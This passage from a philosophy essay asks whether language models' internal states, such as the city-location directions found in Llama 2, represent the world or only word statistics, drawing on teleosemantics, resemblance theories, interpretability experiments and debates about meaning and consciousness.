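Even if training gives a state the function of tracking something, that thing may not be a city. A 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, argues that language models have trouble meeting the requirement for a suitable selection history. It concludes that the activations and features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of a model's answers.

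An example from Williams shows why pretraining might not select for truth. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard, a pretrained model that continued "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. The pretraining loss measures only whether the model is right about what people write. Williams therefore thinks that the task of a purely pretrained model is to produce probable text, while fine-tuning on human ratings can give it the task of answering truthfully. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is more skeptical about fine-tuning. The same example shows why, since a rater who had missed the news would also reward "Warsaw".

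Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can connect a model's internal states to the world. For this, a state must carry information about something and have the function of carrying that information. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because other people have told them about it. They argue that language models get information about the world from people in the same way.

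To show how a state could get the right function, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers only for truthfulness. Preference optimisation then strengthens whatever internal states help the model give the truer answer. Predicting tokens is still the model's immediate function, but its ultimate function now includes describing the world accurately. They also argue that pretraining alone can produce such functions in limited domains, because success at some tasks implicit in the training text depends on more than language.

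One way to decide between these views is to ask whether the feedback depends on the facts or on beliefs about them when the two differ. If a frog eats something that looks like a fly but isn't nutritious, it goes hungry, so its feedback depends on the food. If raters believe something false, the model is rewarded for matching their belief. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly objects that language models get their connection to the world from human raters. On this reasoning, the function of the city direction in a model trained only on ratings would be to track where people think cities are.

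The objection doesn't apply to every kind of reward. When an automatic check runs a program that a model has written, the reward depends on what the program does, whatever anyone believes. If a model planned delivery routes and its reward depended on how soon the van arrived, the reward would depend on where the cities really are. So the same direction could represent different things in two models because developers rewarded them differently.

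Even the rated model is a harder case than this comparison suggests. People's beliefs about Warsaw are mostly true because of facts about Warsaw, so a full explanation of why raters reward certain answers would mention both the city and the beliefs. Biologists' examples have the same complication. A gene in an antelope might change the shape of its haemoglobin, which helps it take up oxygen and so reach richer pasture on higher ground. Selection favoured the gene for the whole chain of effects. The city direction also has a chain of effects. It responds to names, arranges them by location, improves predictions and lowers the loss. History alone doesn't determine which link is the content, and supporters of teleosemantics have been arguing about such cases since the 1980s.

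### Maps that a model uses

Other theories start from resemblance. An internal structure resembles an external one if the relations among its parts mirror those among the external structure's parts. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in some models of route planning, the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest path. The city directions in Llama 2 seem to form a similar map.

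Williams warns that correspondences between internal and external relations are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. He therefore counts a correspondence as representation only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how closely they match the external ones.

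The city direction might represent word statistics rather than real geography. Texts mention some distant cities together very often, such as London and New York, so a layout based on word statistics might place them closer together than a map would. If the model relies on the statistical layout, its internal state resembles the map only because writing partly reflects geography.

But a model whose task is only to predict text could still use real geography to do so. Williams gives the example of imitating someone who is bad at geography, which a model might do by altering the true answer. A map is also a compact way to store distances. A thousand cities form 499,500 pairs, but 2,000 coordinates are enough to work out the distance between any two of them. A map would therefore help a model predict statements about pairs that the training text rarely mentions together. This makes it plausible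 that training selected a map, though it isn't evidence that training did.

Williams proposes a test in which researchers shift the activations closer to the real layout in one run and closer to the statistical layout in another, then see which change helps more. "Helps" should mean giving more probable continuations for a pretrained model, and more correct answers for a model that developers trained to be truthful.

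In 2023, Chen and others ran part of this test on two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Pushing the activations away from a city's correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped slightly. The models therefore used something along these directions. But as Williams notes, the researchers scored the answers by truth instead of probability and didn't test the statistical layout for comparison, so the experiment can't show which of the two layouts the models used.

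Williams's account may allow more unselected states to count as representations than Millikan's does. For Williams, the training history determines what counts as success at the task, while the internal structure only has to help explain that success. Suppose a map arose as a by-product of training, and the model first used it after training, to answer a new kind of question truthfully. If training had given the model the general task of answering truthfully, the map would seem to meet those conditions, even though no update had built or preserved it for that purpose.

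Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models already have robust internal representations. They argue that the models' internal states meet five conditions taken from different theories: they carry information, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a selection process. On the city directions, they note that the layout covers landmarks as well as cities and persists when the prompt is reworded.

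They concede that structure alone can't determine what a state refers to, because different sets of things can share the same structure. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick suggests how a model might overcome this limit. The researchers showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples that named its direction. Even when the examples covered only north and east, GPT-3 could name south and west on new grids, and it could adapt when the researchers rotated the grids. GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough for it to map that structure onto the grids. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 had the structure, but it doesn't show what the structure referred to before the examples fixed its orientation.

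Some of their strongest causal evidence comes from Othello-GPT, where editing the board features changed the predicted moves. But they acknowledge that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which only some moves are grammatical. Othello-GPT's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained on ordinary text represents Warsaw or only the word "Warsaw".

### Meaning from the existing language

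A model's sentences could be meaningful even if its internal states represent nothing. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that philosophers have been wrong to apply theories of mental content, which explain how thoughts come to be about things, to these sentences. Words already have meanings in a language before any particular speaker uses them. When a chatbot writes "Paris is north of Madrid", "Paris" refers to the city because people have an established practice of using the name that way.

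Grindrod develops this idea using Gareth Evans's account of names and Millikan's account of language. On Evans's account, a model can take part in a practice of using a name, but it can't be a "producer" in that practice. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand doesn't take part in any linguistic practice, so its marks mean nothing.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, rejects this conclusion. It argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. It also rejects the reply that a model could defer to the wider community for the meanings of its words.

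Whichever side is right, the meaning of an output is poor evidence about whether the city direction represents anything. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the case to someone who has beliefs but knows no French and reads French sentences aloud phonetically. We can ask whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them without doubting that the person has a mind. If Grindrod is right, we can also accept that a chatbot's sentences refer to Paris without deciding whether anything inside the model refers to Paris.

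### "Only a token predictor"

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a model trained on tokens can have beliefs only about tokens. By the same reasoning, frogs would represent only reproductive success, because that is all natural selection rewards, and neither Millikan nor Neander accepts this conclusion. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a model predict text, since some grasp of physics would help it predict the words in a physics textbook. Their appeal to abilities that developers never explicitly trained is less persuasive, because an ability can be surprising without involving any representation of the world.

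Grzankowski, Downes and Forber ask why anyone who wants to reduce a model to its basic operations should stop at token prediction, since at a lower level the model only does arithmetic. To justify calling it a token predictor rather than a system that does arithmetic, we have to mention what its developers optimised it to do. By that standard, the later stages of training make a chatbot more than a token predictor, but the argument doesn't show that a model with only pretraining is more than one.

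Grzankowski, Downes and Forber have another argument that does cover pretrained models. If one system is trained on baseball and another on baking, both predict tokens, but this doesn't explain why the baseball system can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. They compare reducing a model to token prediction with the "gene's-eye view" in biology, on which genes are the only units of selection. Organisms pass on genes, but explaining which genes spread also requires looking at how whole organisms work. Similarly, a model produces text one token at a time, but explaining which tokens it produces requires looking at the network of relations it has learned.

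This shows that "it predicts tokens" is an incomplete explanation, but not that the model represents the world. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber deliberately leave aside whether models are sensitive to meaning. A model with an internal map and a model with a memorised list of facts about cities would both predict tokens. Finding out which kind Llama 2 is requires the sort of intervention that Williams proposes.

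A parallel argument is that training doesn't select for consciousness, so there is no reason to expect it in a language model. David Chalmers replied to a similar argument about world models in his 2023 essay *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* by noting that evolution only maximises fitness but produced sight and flight, and that minimising prediction error could also produce unexpected capacities. This reply extends to consciousness only if consciousness helps with prediction or accompanies something that does. Chalmers's earlier argument in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) doesn't need this assumption. Natural selection acts on what creatures do, he argued, so it can't favour a conscious creature over a duplicate that behaves identically without any experience. If he is right, evolution didn't select human consciousness for its own sake either, so the lack of such selection in training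 is weak evidence against consciousness in a model, and no evidence for it. Many philosophers also think consciousness depends only on a creature's present physical state, which would make Swampman conscious from his first moment. Dretske disagreed because he thought experience depends on representation, and therefore on history.
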